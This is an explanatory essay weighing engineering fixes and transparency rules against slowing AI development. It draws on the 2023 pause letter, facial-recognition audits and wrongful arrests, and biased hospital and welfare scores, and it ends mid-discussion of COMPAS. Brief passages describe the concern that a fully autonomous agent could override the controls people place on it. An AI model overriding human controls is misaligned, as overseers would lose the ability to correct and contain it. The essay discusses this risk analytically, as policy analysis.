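# Can engineering fixes and transparency rules address AI harms without slowing AI development?

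## The dispute and its terms

The argument over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) took its present shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked the world's AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model (a program that learns from an enormous body of text to produce text of its own). By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Critics replied within days that the real trouble was with products already on sale, which made mistakes, treated some people worse than others, and worked in ways that nobody outside the companies could inspect.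 Many of them argued that better engineering and mandatory transparency could address those faults, and that a pause could not.

### The letter and the replies

The institute's staff, who wrote the letter, gave speed as their main reason. They said laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The dangers they listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent experts to audit compliance. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff conceded that finishing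 the work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months and presented the pause partly as a way to gather political will.

Much of the letter proposes fixes to accompany the pause. The institute asked researchers to focus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust", and it asked governments for auditing and certification, liability for harm, and watermarks on synthetic media. Bengio's *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* likewise calls for more transparency and oversight as well as "a certain slowdown in technological progress".

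The best-known reply came on March 31 from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The institute had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, in its first footnote as evidence of risk. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but objected that the institute had ignored existing harms: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted protection for workers, such as those who suffer trauma from filtering a model's outputs. They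 described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and wanted regulation to shape those decisions, so their objections to the institute were not a defense of the pace of development.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar case to Vice's Motherboard. She called the letter "essentially misdirection" in remarks reproduced by the blog Birchtree, and asked for more openness about training data and capabilities, or for laws on where and when people may use the models. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set a present-day harm against each of the institute's fears. On machine-made propaganda, for instance, they argued that spreading it is harder than writing it, and that people trusting a chatbot's plausible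 errors were the more immediate problem. They thought product safety and consumer protection law were a better model than the containment of nuclear weapons. In April, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published Marcello Ienca's contribution to the dispute, *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons* (2023).

Montgomery and Rossi (2023), leaders of AI ethics at IBM, wrote in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security* that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". Their solutions were ethical design from the start, software that monitors models for bias and records where their data came from, and regulation of risky uses instead of the technology itself. Three policy researchers went further in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls could probably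 handle most problems as they arose, and that a pause would delay medical advances and help China.

These replies take different positions. Gebru and colleagues wanted new, binding duties on companies, while the R Street piece relied largely on existing laws. Some critics of the letter also had little faith in engineering. One, writing in The Conversation, complained that talk of "technical AI safety research" turns social harms into technical projects, and feared that a hurried law would hand accountability to a new auditing industry.

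The signatories were just as mixed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the early ones and heard from 37. Almost none of the 37 had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". In a shorter report for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the respondents shared alarm at companies releasing models that had undergone very little testing and that nobody could interpret. The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, badly skewed, but it shows that people could sign out of dismay at poor engineering. Seven months after the letter, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported that no moratorium had followed.

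### Training, deployment and three kinds of fault

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between training a model and deploying it. In training, developers run a model over many examples and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs come closer to what they want. In deployment, a company puts the finished model to real use. The institute's pause applied only to training above a threshold, which its staff suggested measuring by the amount of computation. Everything already on the market could stay in use. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that a pause would do nothing about the harms of models already in use, but the institute, which was worried about models that did not exist yet, never claimed that it would.

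The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are usually called frontier models. A hospital's risk score or a police force's face-matching program is a deployed system, often far less capable than a frontier model. A halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have changed such systems.

Critics of the pause tend to name three faults in deployed systems, and the same fix does not always work for all of them. Inaccuracy is the simplest. According to AI Snake Oil, the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

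Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. A lender's program that rejects creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones is biased, even if its overall accuracy is high. Accuracy and bias are separate measures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a welfare office runs a fraud check on 1,000 honest claimants from each of two groups, and the program wrongly flags 50 people in the first group and 150 in the second. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants who are flagged, is 5% for the first group and 15% for the second, or 10% overall. If an engineer halves both rates, the program wrongly flags 100 people instead of 200, but members of the second group are still three times as likely to be flagged. If the engineer instead sets both rates to 10%, the gap between the groups disappears, but the program still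 wrongly flags 200 people.

The third fault is opacity, the inability of users, affected people or even developers to see why a system gave an output. The standard example is OpenAI's release of GPT-4, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "opaque to an unprecedented degree". Opacity has two sources that people often confuse. One is secrecy, when a company does not disclose what data it used. The other is that nobody, including the company, knows how billions of numbers combined to produce a particular sentence. A law can end the secrecy, but finding an explanation that the company does not have takes research.

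### Fixes, disclosure, slowdowns and pauses

An engineering fix is a change to a system's data, training, design or safeguards, made to remove a specific fault. For example, developers might add training photographs of people whom a face-matching program often confuses. A fix can be badly conceived as well as badly carried out. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?*, which strongly supports repair, warns that purging training data of bias would leave systems making decisions based on data "that doesn't reflect any reality". The essay favors training systems to decide fairly despite biased data, then auditing the results.

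A transparency measure is a practice or legal duty that lets outsiders learn how a developer built an AI system, how the system performs, or what went wrong. One such measure is an audit, a structured test of a system against stated criteria, ideally done by someone independent of the developer. Disclosure can fix a problem only if someone reads what the company publishes, understands it, and has some power to act on it.

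A slowdown, which some people call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which developers improve the most capable models. A pause is a temporary halt to all training of models above some level of capability. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports both, with a slowdown immediately and a pause when the next model might make humans obsolete. The 2023 letter called for a pause, whereas the head of the AI company Anthropic asked the industry for a slowdown, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

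Another option is to rule out one kind of system altogether, and two critics of the 2023 pause have since proposed this. Luccioni and Mitchell, who had co-signed the Stochastic Parrots reply, both co-wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control the user gives up, from a program whose model has no effect on what happens next to one that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. They accept agents under partial human control but think nobody should build the last kind, because an agent that can write any code might override the controls people put on it. Their proposal limits autonomy and doesn't directly concern speed, but it still restricts development,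 partly out of fear of losing control, so opposing the 2023 pause was evidently compatible with supporting quite strong restraint.

### Two claims in one argument

People who say that engineering fixes and transparency rules are the answer to AI's harms may mean either that these remedies work on the harms deployed systems cause now, or that they make a slowdown unnecessary. The first claim could be true and the second false. For example, a city might fix every fault in its welfare software while a frontier laboratory trained a system that the laboratory could not control.

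The second claim follows from the first only with a further premise, and critics of the pause have supplied several. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?* offers the most ambitious, that "we already know how to solve most of those long-term issues" because a system built to be fair and just today will not harm humanity later. If that is right, every success in fixing a biased score is also evidence about frontier models. The essay gives little support for this premise beyond O'Reilly's inability to imagine an intelligent system choosing a catastrophic goal.

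Gebru and colleagues argued differently, treating the catastrophic harms as hypothetical. On that view, a slowdown has nothing to prevent, and whether fixes work hardly affects the conclusion. Experts have not agreed on a ranking of harms that would settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to pick the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%.

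A third premise is that restraint would fail, or do too much harm, even if the dangers are real. Kapoor and Narayanan make the most careful case for this. They had already recommended resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and they returned to it in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that people will misuse AI. But they expect rivals, including developers who let anyone download their models, to match the leaders within months, which would force a government trying to keep a capability scarce to impose ever harsher controls. They would rather strengthen the targets of attacks by finding and patching flaws in hospital and power-grid software, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Strictly speaking, these are neither engineering fixes nor transparency measures,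 since they change the world around the AI system. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that they and their opponents both support transparency and auditing, and they accept that a few months' delay could help defenders prepare. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) makes a simpler version of the case, with incident monitoring and audits in place of any ban.

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, may have the best answer to all this. He told Struckman and Kupiec that engineers ordinarily release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with the most powerful AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Repair depends on a fault being noticed while the harm is still bearable, as when CNET corrected its 41 articles. The second claim seems to me to depend on whether people would have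 the same chance to correct a loss of control, and whether smaller failures would warn them first.

Some critics add that merely discussing catastrophe harms people now by drawing attention away from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. This is evidence against distraction among individual readers, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it leaves open whether such discussion diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential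 Risk*, looked at laws and company conduct and found the charge largely unsupported, although they grant that some trade-offs exist. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which is relevant when weighing their conclusion.

### What to ask of each case

The first claim can be tested, because there are now a fair number of cases in which someone found a fault, tried a remedy and measured the result. It matters who found the fault, because if outsiders did, the maker's own engineers had missed it or left it alone, and the discovery probably depended on some form of openness. It also matters whether the fix succeeded on the measure its makers chose and, separately, whether the harm fell once people were using the system. The welfare example shows that a program can improve on one measure and not on another, and even a program that improves on every measure can still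 do damage if officials misuse its results.

A company may fix a harmful AI system because its engineers care, or because of a newspaper story, a lawsuit or a statute. If companies made most of their fixes under outside pressure, the case for relying on voluntary fixes is much weaker.

The last question is whether slower frontier development would have made any difference. For a welfare score or a face-matching program, it usually would not have. Critics of the pause can fairly count that in their favor, since the pause would not have helped the people harmed. But it also limits what they can conclude from a successful repair, because fixing a small program with one known fault is weak evidence about a frontier model whose faults nobody has found yet.

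## Facial recognition: public audits, better accuracy and wrongful arrests

Software that analyzes faces is a useful first case because outsiders measured its faults, companies fixed many of them, and the outsiders measured again. Police also use it, so we can ask whether better software led to fewer wrongful arrests.

### The Gender Shades audit and its repeat

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two photo collections that researchers used to test such software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a high score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from portraits of 1,270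 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the portraits by sex and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use.

The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Their overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then ran the same photographs through the new versions and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

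| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The companies named in the audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same paper and tested their own products on this group, but they had not yet received bad publicity themselves. Publicity is therefore a likely cause of the improvements.

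It was not a controlled experiment, though. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their programs to formal portraits. Nor did the publicity lead them all to make an equal effort, since IBM's new version still misjudged about one in six darker-skinned women.

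### What NIST has measured since

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want the software to do. The main public measurements of facial recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests programs that developers submit. NIST distinguishes false negatives, where a program fails to link two photographs of the same person, from false positives, where it links photographs of different people.

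How much an error matters depends on how the program is used. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, and a false negative means the owner has to try again. A police search is one-to-many, comparing one face with a database. NIST scientist Patrick Grother said in the agency's account of its 2019 study that a false positive in such a search "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates that warrant further scrutiny". He and his colleagues had tested 189 programs on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, false positive rates were highest for African American women.

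Programs have improved a good deal since then. NIST still measures how each program's errors vary by age, sex and race in *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025. One developer tested is Cognitec, a German company that supplies the British police. Its false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell between a 2018 version and one submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In slides tracking another developer's results from 2017 to 2026, Grother wrote of "broad durable gains" but warned that customers may keep using old software.

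### What police did with a match

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the US by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, since suspects may never learn that a face search led the police to them.

At least three of the nine happened in Detroit. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. A search with a blurry still from the shop's camera had turned up an old driver's license photo of him. A detective put that photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours. They had already arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, although he had tattoos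 on his arms and the man in the video in his case had none. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and detained her for 11 hours. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

Police elsewhere made similar mistakes. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail after officers matched his face to the photo on a fake license that a shoplifter had left behind. A Louisiana detective got a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana. To get it, the detective told a judge that a "credible source", which was actually a face-matching program, had identified Reid.

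In each of the Detroit cases, the police had both a face recognition match and a witness who picked the suspect from a lineup. But a face search finds the person in a database who looks most like the culprit. If that person is innocent, the lineup contains the best lookalike the program could find, and a witness who picks that photo is repeating the program's mistake instead of checking the match. A more accurate program could make this worse, because it will find a closer lookalike when the culprit's photo is missing from the database.

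Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before they show a witness the matched person's photo, they need independent and reliable evidence that ties that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

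These rules would probably have prevented all three Detroit arrests, however accurate the program was. It is harder to say whether wrongful arrests have become rarer overall, because nine known cases are too few to show a trend and police have been running more searches as the programs have improved. Some critics would not be satisfied by such rules. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

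### The British police database

British police forces can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and they do so about 25,000 times a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, and a program made by Cognitec lists the people who look most similar. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the national measurement institute's test of the program.

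The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested a facial recognition program with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. When the database held another photograph of the volunteer, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so anyone the program listed was a false positive.

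The results of those searches depend heavily on the threshold, the similarity score a photograph must reach before the program lists it. A high threshold keeps out lookalikes but also some correct matches. In the table below, the second column gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The remaining columns give the share that listed somebody when the right person was absent.

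| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

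At 0.80, searches for Black men produced a false positive 0.4% of the time, so Black women account for nearly all of the gap between Black and white people. Women overall had a higher false positive rate than men (3.8% against 1.5%), and people under 42 had a higher rate than older people. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the program then found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore closed the gap in false positives but opened one in correct matches, which shows how different definitions of fairness can conflict.

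A false positive harms somebody in the database, whom police may now treat as a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. To estimate who would be harmed, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest, at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up about 7% of those arrested but 27% of the people the program wrongly ranked first. White men made up 69% of those arrested and 29% of the people wrongly ranked first.

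These figures may well overstate the system's accuracy. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much security footage. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the program many more chances to find a lookalike.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs received the laboratory's early findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold. The higher threshold significantly reduced bias, according to the council's own documents. But the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. Nobody has published how many of the lost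 leads pointed to the right person, so it isn't clear how much the higher threshold hurt investigations.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use, but it may be 0.80 or below. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the police's setting, the program finds the right person over 99% of the time when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the program reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

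Outsiders could not press for a repair because they did not know about the fault. Ministers heard of it in October 2024, according to the government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it only in the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The British police went back to the old setting after their confidential audit, whereas Microsoft and IBM released new versions within months of a public audit that named them.

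When the Home Office did publish, it announced a replacement program from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' faces, and the Home Office said that police could run it at settings with no significant difference between groups. Until the new program was ready, the ministry required a trained operator and then an investigator to look at every match, and to find other evidence before acting on it.

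That safeguard failed within weeks. In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the program had matched him with a suspect who, according to Choudhury, looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He offered evidence that he had been in meetings in Southampton that day, but the police held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", yet the force defended it as lawful because officers had compared the images themselves. The database held his photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked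 him on a night out.

The problems went beyond the officer in his case. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published a review of these searches, which Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and some acted on a match before looking for anything to confirm it. Other users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month the Home Office set out plans for legislation in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

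### Live cameras and the arithmetic of rare events

Police also use facial recognition live. A camera, often on a van, scans everyone who walks past and compares each face with a watchlist. Almost everyone who passes is not on the watchlist, so even a very low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces in a city center, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system detects 90% of wanted people and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

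- True alerts: 90% of 10 is 9.
- False alerts: 0.1% of the other 99,990 is about 100.
- Share of alerts that are right: 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

This system is 99.9% accurate on innocent people, but eleven out of twelve of its alerts would be false. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would still leave about 10 false alerts for every 9 true ones. Detecting every wanted person would add only one more true alert. The main difficulty is that wanted people are rare, which no change to the software will alter.

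Real deployments have similar proportions. Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police began using live cameras in December 2025 and had scanned about 100,000 faces and made six arrests by the time of Choudhury's complaint.

In March 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, disclosed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its use of live facial recognition after finding potential problems with accuracy and bias. The pause began in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

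Essex police had commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test its cameras, and 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. The system recognized 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants correctly than others. The chief finding was therefore about missed matches among people who were not Black, whereas the problem in the national database had been false matches.

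False matches were rare in Chelmsford, but four of the six were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If errors fell at random, four or more of the six would involve Black people only about 4% of the time. This suggests bias, but the calculation rests on only six people. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) emphasizes a separate test in which the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias at three settings, including the one Essex used.

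Essex resumed using facial recognition in April 2026, after working with the supplier, Corsight AI, on the results and revising its own procedures. Corsight has since announced 57 arrests from 353,000 scanned faces, with no false matches. That is surprisingly good, because the laboratory's test found a false positive rate of 0.017% with a watchlist of 18,000 people, which would give about 60 false alerts for 353,000 faces. Essex may now use a shorter watchlist or a stricter setting, or Corsight may count only the alerts on which officers acted.

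### Limiting a use without slowing development

Detroit's rules, the higher threshold and the Essex pause all restrict what police may do with a program, however accurate it is. US regulators went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its cameras had led staff to confront innocent customers as shoplifters and to search an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, partly because false positives were more common in Black and Asian neighborhoods.

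Such limits hinder policing to different degrees. The Home Office credits live cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes that include rape and domestic abuse, and a force that stops using its camera vans gives up arrests like these. Detroit's settlement hinders police less, because detectives can still use the search to find leads and the further evidence they need is what a careful detective would want anyway.

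None of these limits slowed the development of AI. Essex stopped one use of one product for about eight months, and Corsight could keep improving its software meanwhile. The British database suffered from outdated software. By 2025 Cognitec had reached version 5.9 of its program, according to Biometric Update, but the police were still running version 5.5. A slowdown in AI development that included face-matching software might have kept the worse version in use for longer.

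## Correcting biased scores: a US hospital programme and Amsterdam's welfare checks

Face matching has a right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Hospitals and welfare offices use software for vaguer questions, such as which patients need extra care or which applications deserve a second look. Developers of such software must choose something measurable to stand in for what they care about, and that choice can introduce bias. Researchers traced the bias in a US hospital score to such a choice and removed most of the bias, at least on past records. Amsterdam's repair of a welfare model also worked on past records but failed when the city tried the model on live applications.

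### The hospital score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, these commercial tools score about 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

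At any given score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. The software did not use race as an input, so the bias came about in a less direct way:

1. The software took in a year of insurance claims for each patient, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs.
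2. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of medical need.
3. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year on average for the same number of chronic illnesses.
4. A Black patient therefore got a lower score than an equally ill white patient, and had to be sicker to reach the cut-off.

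All the patients had insurance, so something other than lack of insurance must explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and they also point to mistrust between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were due.

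An engineer who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no bias. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care for Black patients later cost $35,541 on average, and care for white patients cost $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, and because they knew what the makers had trained the software to predict. Outside researchers rarely get that much access to a commercial product.

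They estimated the size of the bias with a simulation that swapped white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulated figure only measures how far the score was from treating equally sick people alike, and no working software achieved it.

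To test a fix, researchers trained new versions of the software on two-thirds of the records and tried them on the rest. When the software predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of risk scores were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead, with race still excluded, the share was 26.7%. The change made the score somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, down from 16.5%. But they accounted for 14.8% of chronic conditions, up from 10.5%, and the purpose of the care programme was to manage those conditions.

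Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health, as the researchers suggested, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company cooperated before the study came out, which makes this a better example of voluntary repair than the face-analysis audits, although outsiders still had to find the fault.

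All these gains were measured on past data. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to put a better score into a future version of the product. Their study doesn't show that any hospital used the repaired score, or that any patient received more care or became healthier because of it.

Doctors' decisions also affect who benefits. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random from people with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias, which is discouraging for anyone who counts on human review to catch a biased score.

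Later researchers have tried to make this kind of repair easier to repeat. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified a less biased prediction target using the records of only 1,024 patients, though this study also relied on past data.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

The hospital's records contained a better prediction target than cost, so the repair was fairly easy. But a better target can't resolve every conflict. Even if a developer predicts the right outcome equally well for everyone, reasonable measures of fairness will give conflicting results when that outcome is more common in one group than in another.

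Suppose a welfare office's program checks 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Serious errors appear in 50% of group A's applications and 20% of group B's. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the faulty applications, and 80% of the applications it flags are faulty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Sound applications flagged | 100 | 40 |
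| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

One flag in five is wrong in both groups, and a faulty application has the same chance of going unflagged. But an applicant who made no mistake is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more faulty applications, so the program makes more correct flags there and, at the same error rate, more wrong ones too. Those wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of applicants who made no mistake, 500 in group A compared with 800 in group B.

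An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but if 80% of the flags must still be right, the program would catch only 20% of group A's faulty applications, against 80% of group B's. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% instead would mean wrongly flagging 160 of its members, and only half of the flags in that group would be right.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

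false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who are true cases. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the program misses. The formula comes from counting the flags in a group of N people. The group contains pN true cases, of which the program flags pN × (1 − FNR). For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which means one wrong flag for every four right ones when PPV is 80%. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate. For group A the rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the program never flags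 anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to the first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016), COMPAS had rated as high-risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white ones. It had missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

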